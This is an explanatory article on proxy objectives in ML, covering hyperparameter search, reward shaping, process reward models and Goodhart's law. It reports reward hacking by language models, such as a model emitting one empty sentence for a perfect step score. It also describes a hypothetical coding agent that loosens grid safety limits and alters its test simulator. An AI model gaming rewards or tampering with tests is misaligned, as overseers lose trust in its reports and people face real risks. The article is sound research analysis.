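B is ahead until epoch 4, and A is ahead from then on. If 27 or more of the other settings behave like B, successive halving discards A after one epoch, even if A would have been the best of all 81. Averaging over several checkpoints makes early comparisons less noisy, as Heineman and colleagues found for partly trained models, but it can't correct this error, because A really is worse after one epoch.

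Hyperband hedges against crossing learning curves when nobody knows how early runs can be safely compared. It repeats successive halving with new random settings each time, with starting groups that range from many short runs to a few long ones.

| Settings at the start | Epochs before the first cut | Total epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1 | 405 |
| 34 | 3 | 363 |
| 15 | 9 | 351 |
| 8 | 27 | 378 |
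| 5 | 81 (no cut) | 405 |

The whole procedure takes 1,902 epochs, almost five times as many as the first group alone but less than a third of 6,561. In the last three groups, Hyperband first compares settings after epoch 4, so a setting like A would beat those like B. However, these groups contain only 28 settings. If 1 in 81 possible settings is as good as A, the chance that the 28 include at least one is only 29%. If 1 in 10 is, the chance is 95%. Hyperband therefore protects well against crossing curves only when good settings are fairly common.

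A developer could also correct the short runs with a few full ones, as Feng and colleagues do at Meta.

### Agents that search with short runs

AI agents can now run this kind of search. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes a simple example, the program autoresearch by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Its agent works in a loop: it changes the training code, checks whether the model got better, and undoes the change if it didn't. Unlike successive halving, this loop doesn't need a list of settings in advance, because the agent can use earlier results to decide what to try next.

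Karpathy tried it on nanochat, his small open-source project for training language models. The project keeps a leaderboard of how long it takes to train a model that matches GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, on a combined benchmark score. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent spent about two days on a model of depth 12, tried roughly 700 changes, and kept about 20 that lowered the loss on text held out from training. Blockchain News' *Karpathy’s Autoresearch Boosts Nanochat Training* (2026), which summarises Karpathy's own post, reports that these changes carried over to a model of depth 24 and cut the leaderboard time from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

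In a comment on the forum Hacker News (2026), Karpathy wrote that a second round had cut the time further, to 1.65 hours. He added that some of the useful changes were new pieces of architecture, which tuning existing settings would not have produced. Another commenter asked whether the lower loss had improved performance in general. The leaderboard provides a partial answer, because a time counts only if the model reaches GPT-2's benchmark score.

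This is good evidence that the gains carried over to a model twice as deep, but weaker evidence about large commercial models, since the bigger nanochat model costs less than $100 to train. The leaderboard time reflects all 20 changes together, so some of them may have had no effect at depth 24.

*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed first-hand account of a similar system, though its main results come from the same short runs the agents used to search for training recipes. Across three tasks, agents ran 1,197 trials without a human choosing or repairing any of them. On nanochat at depth 12, they raised the combined benchmark score from 0.162 to 0.224, a 39% improvement. Only 5 of the 200 trials on this task beat the best result up to that point.

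An important step in that task was finding and replacing a slow calculation, and the agents used the time saved to train on more text. Faster code also helps in longer runs, so this gain seems more likely to carry over than one from a learning rate tuned for a small model. But the starting score of 0.162 comes from a single run, so chance could account for some of the improvement.

Short runs let agents learn from many results, including failures. In one of Ning and colleagues' tasks, agents tried to train an image classifier as quickly as possible, but a trial counted only if the classifier reached 96% accuracy. Trials that fell short still returned their time and accuracy, so the next agent could see how close they had come. On another task, agents that could read the record of earlier trials improved the starting recipe by 0.73% in 200 trials, compared with 0.33% for agents without the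 record.

Changes to model size are among the most likely to mislead in short runs. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) describes an agent's search in which the largest gain came from making the network narrower. A narrower network can complete more training steps within the same short time limit, but a wider one may still do better in a longer run, just as setting A overtakes setting B. nanochat's rules guard against part of this problem by requiring improvements to work at several depths.

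Some researchers are trying to reduce the compute the search needs even further. *AutoLLMResearch* (2026) trains an agent to use results from low-compute experiments to choose settings for high-compute ones. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) trains models on predicted experimental results, so they need fewer real runs. If those predictions are about short runs, the search relies on estimates of results that are themselves proxies for the results of longer runs.

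## Intermediate rewards in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to high rewards. If the only reward comes at the end of a long attempt, most attempts give the program little to learn from, so developers often add rewards for steps along the way. These intermediate rewards are dense proxies for the final result, and training optimises them directly.

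The program, or agent, observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a reward and continues from the new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. The return is the total reward from one attempt,

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the first action, r₂ for the second and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training looks for the policy with the highest average return. A chess program might get 1 for winning and 0 otherwise, so every reward before the last move is zero.

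### Why one final reward is hard to learn from

Suppose a corridor is 20 steps long, with a reward at the far end. At each step, an untrained agent chooses at random between moving forward and going back to the start. It needs 20 forward moves in a row to reach the end, which has a probability of 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. This takes about 2.1 million moves on average, and each extra step of corridor doubles the number. If a wrong move took the agent back only one step, it would need about 420 moves. Until the agent first reaches the end, every return is zero and it has nothing to learn from. With a reward for each forward move, it could learn each choice in a few tries.

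Even when the agent reaches a reward, the return doesn't show which actions earned it, which is known as the credit-assignment problem. A chess program that loses after playing 39 good moves and one terrible one gets a return of zero for all 40, and must compare many games to find the bad move. If a return is the sum of 100 independent contributions with equal variances, one from each action, it has 100 times the variance of a single contribution. By Lehr's rule, detecting the effect of changing one action then takes 100 times as many attempts as it would if the agent could see that action's contribution directly.

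### A bonus that changes the goal

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It gained reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and lost none on the rest.

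*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives a smaller example. Each move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and each move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. Moving forward and then back earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, so an agent with unlimited time gets a higher return by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

### Bonuses that cancel

The obvious repair is to take away as many points for moving back as the agent earned for moving forward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. A move from state s to state s′ then earns a bonus of

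F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the original reward. They proved that a bonus of this form never changes which policies are optimal.

To see why, add up the discounted bonuses from an attempt that passes through states s₀, s₁, … s_T:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))]

The opening bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the next one contributes −γΦ(s₁). Every potential except the first and last cancels in the same way, which leaves

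γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential of the final state is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The same is true of an attempt that never ends if γ is below 1, because γ^T shrinks to zero. This term changes the return of every policy that starts from s₀ by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best and, as Klassen notes, near-optimal policies remain near-optimal.

Suppose an agent can ride around a loop of three states, A, B and C, with potentials of 0, 3 and 6. The table compares a bonus of 3 for progress with a potential-based bonus.

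| Move | Bonus for progress only | Potential-based bonus, γ = 1 | Potential-based bonus, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 3 | 3 | 2.7 |
| B → C | 3 | 3 | 2.4 |
| C → A | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| Whole lap | 6 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, the lap's discounted rewards add up to zero: 2.7 + 0.9 × 2.4 − 0.81 × 6 = 0. If each move also subtracts 1 point, a lap earns 3 points with the progress bonus but loses 3 with the potential-based one when γ is 1, so the agent has no reason to circle under the potential-based bonus.

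The condition on the final state is easy to break by accident. If attempts can also end when time runs out, and the potential doesn't drop to zero at that point, the agent can earn points by waiting near the goal.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any bonus not of this form changes the optimal policy in at least one environment. In a particular environment, other changes to the reward can leave the optimal policy the same, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out the full set of them.

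The theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning. The ideal potential for a state is the highest average return the agent can get from there. With that potential, the best action in every state earns zero on average and every worse action earns less, so the agent only has to look one move ahead. But finding those returns would require solving the problem first, so in practice the designer has to estimate them. In one of Ng and colleagues' tests, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. Their potential rises with each flag by a fifth of the task's estimated length. If the estimate is about 40 moves, each flag earns 8 points.

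A bad potential can make learning slower than no bonus at all. If the designer of the 20-step corridor gets the potential backwards, the agent loses a point for every forward move. Going forward is still the best policy, but all the agent's feedback counts against it until the agent first reaches the reward.

### Redistributing the final return

A computer can also learn from finished attempts which steps deserve credit. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) trains a neural network with a memory to predict, after each step, the final return. Each step's new reward is the change in that prediction. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and a loss 0, and the predictions after an agent's four moves are 0.3, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.8. The rewards for the moves are 0.3, 0, 0.5 and 0. If the agent wins, it gets the remaining 0.2 at the end. If it loses, the final reward is −0.8, which brings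 the total to 0.

The new rewards always add up to the original return, so the best policy stays the same even if the predictions are poor. The intermediate predictions cancel in the sum, as the potentials do in potential-based shaping, but the network learns its predictions from data and can use the whole history of an attempt. If the predictions are accurate, nearly all the credit goes to the step responsible for it.

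To test this, Arjona-Medina and colleagues designed a task in which only the first two of 20 moves matter. The right pair loses 50 points immediately and earns 150 at the end, while any other pair earns 50 immediately. RUDDER learned the right pair much faster than three kinds of potential-based shaping. On 52 Atari video games, it had a higher final score than the standard method on 29 and a lower one on 23, a split that two equally good methods could easily produce. The gains were considerable on four games that the researchers selected for their long delays. They also warn that redistribution can create spurious rewards, which make learning harder.

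*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes a simpler method, which spreads the return evenly over all the steps. A useful action then stands out only because it appears more often in successful attempts.

### Scoring the steps of a solution

When a language model learns to solve maths problems, it usually gets a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it's wrong. This doesn't show which step of a long solution went wrong, and it rewards faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. A process reward model is a separate model that scores each step.

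In early work, people judged the reasoning steps. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) describes a 2022 study in which Uesato and colleagues found that training on final answers needed fewer labels but often produced unreliable reasoning, while feedback on steps substantially reduced reasoning errors. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI introduced PRM800K, a large set of human judgements of steps in maths solutions, which researchers still use to train step scorers.

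Labelling every step is expensive, so later methods estimate step quality from final answers. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) describes one such method, Math-Shepherd, which labels a step by whether it can lead to a correct answer. A model can estimate this by completing the solution several times from each step. If 6 of 8 continuations after step 3 reach the right answer but only 1 of 8 after step 4 does, step 4 probably contains a mistake. This takes a lot of computation, since a 10-step solution needs 80 continuations at 8 per step. The success rate is also an imperfect measure of a step's correctness, because a model can recover from a wrong step or get stuck after a correct one.

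*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids continuations by training a model to judge each step of a solution and then the final answer. The model is rewarded only if it judges the final answer correctly. With 3,200 labelled solutions, it scored higher on ProcessBench, which tests finding the first wrong step, than any other trained step scorer in the comparison.

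Once a step scorer exists, developers have to decide how to turn its scores into rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines each step's reward as the probability that the solution so far will lead to a correct answer, and the solution's reward as a discounted sum of these. Without discounting, a 10-step solution with a probability of 0.9 at every step earns a reward of 9. Adding ten steps that keep the probability at 0.9 doubles the reward to 18 without making a correct answer more likely, much like rewarding the bicycle for each lap.

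If each step were instead rewarded by the change in estimated probability, a padding step that left the estimate at 0.9 would get 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. This would be a potential-based bonus, as long as the model still got the real reward for a correct answer and the potential dropped to zero at the end. Without the real reward, the changes add up to the scorer's final estimate minus its initial one. Training would then maximise the estimated chance of success, which is safe only if the model can't raise the estimate without improving its real chance of success.

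*Stop Summation* (2025) reports that adding up the scores of a solution's steps made training collapse almost from the start. It instead values each point in a solution by the lowest step score from there on, so extra steps can never raise the value. Across three base models, this method matched the performance of training on final answers with 30% as many training steps. The best model came from also checking final answers for a tenth of the data.

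### Steps that a program can check

Palandye and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward without using a learned scorer. They trained a small language model (0.5 billion parameters) on school arithmetic problems with worked solutions. The step reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the worked solution. They also tried mixtures of this reward and the usual reward for the final answer.

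| Weight on steps | Weight on final answer | Accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% |

The step reward raised accuracy by 10 points more than the final-answer reward did, but it used the worked solutions, which the final-answer reward didn't have. The last calculation in these problems is also usually the answer, so the step reward partly includes the outcome.

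The abstract claims that the model trained only on steps also reasoned better, but the paper's results suggest it reasoned worse. On a sample of 45 problems, its reasoning was well-formed 22% of the time, compared with 40% for the model trained on final answers and 60% for the model with a weight of 0.9 on steps. The steps-only model also wrote much longer solutions than necessary, even though the reward penalised excessive length.

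Step checks may not work as well outside arithmetic. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes many attempts to reward steps in linear algebra and logic problems, including matching intermediate values and using another language model as a judge. None helped, across three model sizes and two datasets. The designs that seemed plausible also differed widely between tasks.

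### Steps that a model judges

Gadetsky and colleagues compared two scorers trained on the same solutions. One learned from human labels for the steps. The other learned, without labels, to place the first error at the position that an existing language model rated most plausible. When the scorers picked the best of eight answers from a 7-billion-parameter model, they did about equally well, averaging 60.0% and 60.1% accuracy on three maths benchmarks.

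Their performance as training rewards was very different. The table shows average accuracy on the same benchmarks after training with each reward alone.

| Model trained | Final-answer reward | Scorer with human labels | Scorer without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2% | 45.8%* | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6% | Collapsed | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% | Collapsed | 48.6%* |

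(*Measured at the last saved copy before the model began to exploit the scorer.)

With the human-labelled scorer, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations. The scorer without labels did better than the final-answer reward for all three models, by 1 to 4 points, though one model eventually exploited it too. The starred results somewhat overstate what a developer would get in practice, because the developer would have to notice the exploitation in time to stop. Gadetsky and colleagues can't fully explain why their scorer was harder to exploit, but it wasn't because it was better at finding errors, since they acknowledge that it may lag behind the best supervised scorers on ProcessBench.

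In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied what models learn when they exploit step scores. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME, a difficult American school maths competition, using only the scores from one of two public scorers.

With the Skywork scorer, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. The model had learned to write elaborate but faulty solutions. To find out how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the solutions without changing the mathematics. On a later year's problems, the untrained model had an average reward of 0.246 and the trained model 0.641, but rewording cut the trained model's average to 0.472. Style therefore accounted for about 43% of the gain. The rest came from the content of the solutions, which was not necessarily correct.

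The Qwen scorer was even easier to exploit. It detects the first mistake in a solution, and Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score as the reward. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached a perfect 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no mistakes. Using the lowest score removes the incentive to pad a solution, but a model can still earn a high reward by leaving out anything that might be wrong.

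Low accuracy alone doesn't show that step scores were the worse choice. These problems were very hard for such a small model, and Tiwari and colleagues describe no comparison run with final-answer rewards. The gap between reward and accuracy is still clear evidence of overoptimisation, in which a model's proxy score rises while the outcome stagnates or gets worse.

It is also hard to predict which scorer will fail. Tiwari and colleagues searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of faulty solutions. The best string for the small Skywork scorer raised its average score on eight new solutions from 0.31 to 0.92. No string worked on the Qwen scorer, yet it later failed badly in training. *EST-PRM* (2026) tested five public scorers with edits that didn't change whether a solution was correct. Some scorers reacted most to added steps and others to where a step appeared. A scorer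 that was more accurate on ordinary solutions could be less robust to these edits.

### When final answers give no signal

Most training for reasoning still rewards only the outcome, according to *ConsensusBench* (2026). A common method samples several answers to each problem and rewards each one relative to the group's average. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and gives eight answers, there is a 92% chance that they are all wrong. When they are, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from them. Step rewards can help most in cases like this, which present the same difficulty as the corridor problem.

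Agents that take many actions before they get a result face the same difficulty. *RSPO* (2026) notes that training them on outcomes alone is often slow, and that step rewards speed up training but can conflict with the outcome. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes a method for search agents in which a language model scores each turn after the search ends, when it can see the whole search and the correct answer. Seeing both makes judging easier, but the scoring requires extra computation, and any errors in it carry over into the rewards.

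Another option is to break the outcome into smaller results that a program can verify just as reliably, which is the approach *ConsensusBench* takes.

Developers can also limit when learned scores count toward the reward. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes two methods that do this in opposite ways. Posterior-GRPO, which trains models to write code, adds the step reward only when the outcome is correct. The model gets no step reward for a fluent but incorrect attempt, but it also gets no help with problems it never solves. ARBOR, a method for search agents, adds step scores when the outcome rewards give no signal. This helps with the hardest problems, but if every attempt has failed, there is no correct result to check the step scores against.

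## Why selecting on a proxy weakens its correlation with the outcome

When Tiwari and colleagues trained a model on step scores, one scorer's reward reached a perfect 1.0 while accuracy fell to zero. This is an extreme case of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known version is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Many proxies keep working after people start selecting on them, so her version is too pessimistic if taken literally. Whether a proxy keeps working depends on why it differs from the outcome.

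### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which selecting on a proxy can weaken its correlation with the outcome. The simplest, called regressional Goodhart, is noise in the proxy. Selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raised the scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone and gets some tall players who aren't very good.

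In extremal Goodhart, selection leads outside the range in which the relation between proxy and outcome held. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds above its design limit. An engineer who learned how readings relate to damage in ordinary storms will then underestimate the damage from the worst ones.

Causal Goodhart happens when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the outcome. For example, a teacher can raise pupils' recorded marks by altering them, without teaching the pupils anything. The heart drugs in CAST and the notifications sent every seven days are less obvious cases. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes how it could happen with language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a learned proxy may reward length, and selecting on it will then produce longer answers that are no better.

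Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the British paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them to collect it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to appear more selective and improve their ratings.

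### Picking the best of many noisy scores

Suppose the proxy and the outcome each follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. Someone picks the option with the highest proxy score from a number of options. The table shows the average result.

| Number of options | Proxy score of the pick | Outcome of the pick | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
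| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.31 | 1.54 |

The shortfall grows with the number of options, but the outcome keeps improving. Selecting directly on the outcome among 100 options would yield 2.51 on average. Selecting on the proxy therefore achieves 60% of the possible gain, however many options there are.

To see why the outcome can't fall here, write the proxy S as the outcome Y plus an independent error e, with both Y and e following bell curves around zero. Their variances are σ_Y² and σ_e². Now choose a number b so that Y − bS has no covariance with S:

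Cov(Y − bS, S) = σ_Y² − b(σ_Y² + σ_e²) = 0

For variables that jointly follow a bell curve, zero covariance means independence. Knowing S therefore says nothing about Y − bS, which is zero on average, so

E[Y | S] = bS, where b = σ_Y² / (σ_Y² + σ_e²)

When the correlation is 0.6, b is 0.36. If the outcome has a standard deviation of 1, the highest S among 100 options averages about 4.2, of which 1.5 comes from the outcome and 2.7 from luck.

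Since b is always positive, a higher score means a higher expected outcome. This kind of noise makes selection less effective but can't make the average outcome fall.

*Embedded Agency* says this seems to be the easiest kind of Goodhart to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount. Multiplying every score by 0.36 corrects the forecasts but leaves the options in the same order, so it doesn't improve the choice. Discounting can change the order if some scores are noisier than others. For example, a score of 4 with a b of 0.2 predicts an outcome of 0.8, while a score of 3 with a b of 0.5 predicts 1.5.

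The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this is just unavoidable error and has little to do with Goodhart's law, which suggests that something unexpected has gone wrong. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it the most fundamental of the four effects because it affects every inexact measure. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but separating noise from the other mechanisms is useful because the option with the highest score is still the best choice if noise is the only problem and affects all options equally.

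### Weaker correlation among the top candidates

Suppose an employer gives every applicant a test whose scores correlate at 0.6 with later job performance. If the employer hires only applicants with high scores, the correlation among the people hired will be lower. Statisticians call this restriction of range.

| Group | Variance of test scores | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 1.00 | 0.60 |
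| Top half | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Top 10% | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Top 1% | 0.10 | 0.23 |

Performance equals 0.6 times the test score plus other influences with a variance of 0.64. Selecting on the test reduces the variation in test scores but not in the other influences. Among the top 10%, test scores have a variance of 0.17, so they contribute 0.36 × 0.17, or about 0.06, to a total variance of 0.70. The correlation of 0.29 is the square root of their share, 0.087.

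The test still works, since an extra point on it goes with an extra 0.6 points of performance in every group. An employer who looked only at the people it had hired might wrongly conclude that the test was useless, drop it and start hiring weaker applicants. But the test is a poor way to choose between finalists who all did well on it, so a second measure would help more at that stage.

### When a few errors are very large

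The outcome kept improving in the example with 10,000 options because very large errors are extremely rare under a bell curve. The result changes if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning the chance of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose half of all options are good (outcome 1) and half are bad (outcome 0), and each option's score is its outcome plus an independent error. The table compares two error distributions with the same mean (1.5) and variance (0.75), so the correlation between score and outcome is 0.5 in both cases. The heavy-tailed error exceeds any number x above 1 with probability 1/x³.

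| Minimum score | Good options among those selected, bell-curve error | Good options among those selected, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72% | 89% |
| 3 | 87% | 77% |
| 5 | 99% | 66% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 58% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 51% |

To reach the same score, a bad option needs an error one point larger than a good option does. Far out on a bell curve, an error one point larger is much less likely, so nearly all the options with very high scores are good. With the heavy tail, an error above 100 is only 3% less likely than one above 99, so a score of 100 is almost no help in predicting the outcome. Mild selection raises the share of good options from 50% to 89%, but stricter selection loses nearly all of that gain.

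Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of the outcome and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average outcome of the selected options returns to the population average as the minimum score rises. "Catastrophic" here means that selection becomes no better or worse than a random choice. If the error's tail is light enough and outcomes have no upper limit, the average outcome instead rises without limit.

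*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) describes the same pattern as a negative correlation between proxy and goal among the top scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls this strong Goodhart. In weak Goodhart, the correlation among top scores falls only to zero, so further selection neither helps nor harms the goal.

Heavy tails can also make a common safeguard in training language models fail. The safeguard limits the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, which measures, in nats, how far the distribution of answers has moved. Suppose errors follow the 1/x³ rule, and the trained model gives an answer with an error above 10,000 once in every 1,000 answers. Its average score rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.02 nats because the other 999 answers are unchanged.

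Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, which predict how highly people would rate an answer. The scores that one of them gave to 16,000 answers from a chatbot roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for text that this model scored highly, but didn't find a way to raise the average score much with a small change to the chatbot. A chatbot changed to produce the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original, and its average score would rise by less than 0.03.

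This is reassuring about those two models, but neither test can rule out rare errors that the researchers didn't find. The guarantee for light tails also requires the error to be independent of the outcome, and Kwa and colleagues write that this seems not to hold in practice.

### A flaw in a rare option

Selecting on a proxy can do worse than choosing at random when the proxy's error is concentrated in bad options. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a question.

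| Answer | How often the model gives it | Acceptability | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Across the model's ordinary answers, the correlation between proxy score and acceptability is 0.88. Suppose a developer draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Answers drawn | Average acceptability of the answer kept |
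|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.47 |

Selecting from four draws mostly replaces B with A, but a set of 100 draws includes C 87% of the time, and C is then selected over both. C is too rare in ordinary use to lower the correlation much, so selection can give a worse result here, where the correlation is 0.88, than in the bell-curve example, where it is 0.6.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) finds the same rise and fall in a slightly larger model. As the number of draws increases, the true reward rises to about 0.68, then falls towards 0.10. With another proxy that overrates an already common answer, selection makes the result worse from the start.

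### Proxies that are safe under every policy

Skalse and colleagues looked for proxies that remain safe no matter how an agent optimises them. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean three rooms, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner prefers the second option. A proxy that counts the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen never reverses the owner's ranking, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

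That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. If it cleans the attic half the time and nothing else, it scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. If it cleans the attic 40% of the time and the kitchen every time, it scores lower on the proxy, at 0.4, but is worth more to the owner, at 1.4.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If an agent can use any policy, including ones that choose actions at random, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Small changes to a policy can shift these frequencies in any feasible direction. If the two rewards disagree about even one such direction, they will rank some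 pair of policies in opposite orders.

Considering only policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy doesn't help. The potential-based bonuses in the previous section do pass the test, because they leave the ranking of policies unchanged.

More proxies are safe if the agent has only a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues show that there is then always an unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds that their proof works only if the policies' action frequencies don't all lie on one line.

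### Running into a limit

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises a geometric account by Karwowski and colleagues. In this account, the action frequencies of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. The best policies for the proxy and the true reward diverge once optimisation reaches a face on which the two rewards disagree.

Suppose a teacher can divide up to 10 hours a week with a class between test practice and ordinary teaching. An hour of test practice adds 3 points to test scores and 1 to learning, while an hour of ordinary teaching adds 2 to each.

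| Hours of practice | Hours of teaching | Test scores | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 13 | 7 |
| 6 | 4 | 26 | 14 |
| 8 | 2 | 28 | 12 |
| 10 | 0 | 30 | 10 |

While the teacher has spare hours, adding practice and teaching raises both scores and learning. Once the week is full, the teacher can raise scores only by replacing teaching with practice, and each hour swapped adds 1 point to scores and takes 1 from learning. Each activity has the same effects as before, but the teacher has no spare hours left to improve both measures at once.

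### Worst cases and limited optimisation

One objection to the results on hackability is that they concern the worst pair of policies, which limited optimisation may never reach. Skalse and colleagues accept much of this objection and call their own definition "arguably too strict". For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change instead would do a great deal of good but score badly on dishes. The dishwashing score counts as hackable because of that possibility, even though the possibility gives no reason to worry about the robot.

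The bell-curve example supports the objection. A proxy with a correlation of 0.6 ranks about 30% of pairs in the wrong order, yet picking the option with the highest score improves the expected outcome no matter how many options there are.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a more practical definition of hacking. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, and hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy lowers the true reward below what the base policy achieves. If a teacher starts with 5 hours each of teaching and practice, learning stands at 15, so moving to 10 hours of practice counts as hacking. The same move is an improvement if the teacher starts with 6 hours of practice and no teaching, because learning then stands at only 6.

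The objection is right that we can't infer how often harm occurs from hackability. But the theorem shows that nobody can guarantee a proxy is safe under unlimited optimisation unless it ranks policies as the true reward does. The evidence for a proxy therefore has to cover the amount and kind of optimisation that people plan to use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, but notes that stronger optimisation doesn't always reduce performance on the target.

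### A model of unlimited and limited optimisation

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models an agent that knows its environment perfectly and picks the policy with the best expected proxy score. Most outcomes the agent could cause are bad, but random behaviour is fairly safe because reaching the bad ones takes skill.

Their example is a coding agent that maintains software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. An incompetent agent would struggle to get any change accepted. A very capable one could loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. Reported outages would fall, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout would rise.

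Marklund and colleagues calculate how much information about people's preferences a proxy needs to prevent this. In their simplest case, each outcome is safe with probability q and attainable with probability a. For the agent to reach a safe outcome with probability v, the proxy must contain at least

(1/a) × [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))]

bits. The bracket is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome. The factor 1/a arises because most safe outcomes turn out to be unattainable, so the proxy has to identify many alternatives.

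If 1 outcome in 1,000 is safe, 1 in a million is attainable and v is 0.9, the minimum is about 8.5 million bits, or roughly a megabyte, which is easy to provide. Marklund and colleagues expect real tasks to require far more. They suggest that specifying a single outcome of the coding agent's work might take terabytes, and that the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

The bound assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. This is a strong assumption, since a proxy that has learned to score one blackout as bad can probably score another as bad too. Marklund and colleagues also analyse groups of outcomes that share the same value, and argue that grouping may not help much if similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. But this analysis still assumes that nothing learned about one group applies to another, so it doesn't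 show how much information a proxy needs when preferences follow broader patterns.

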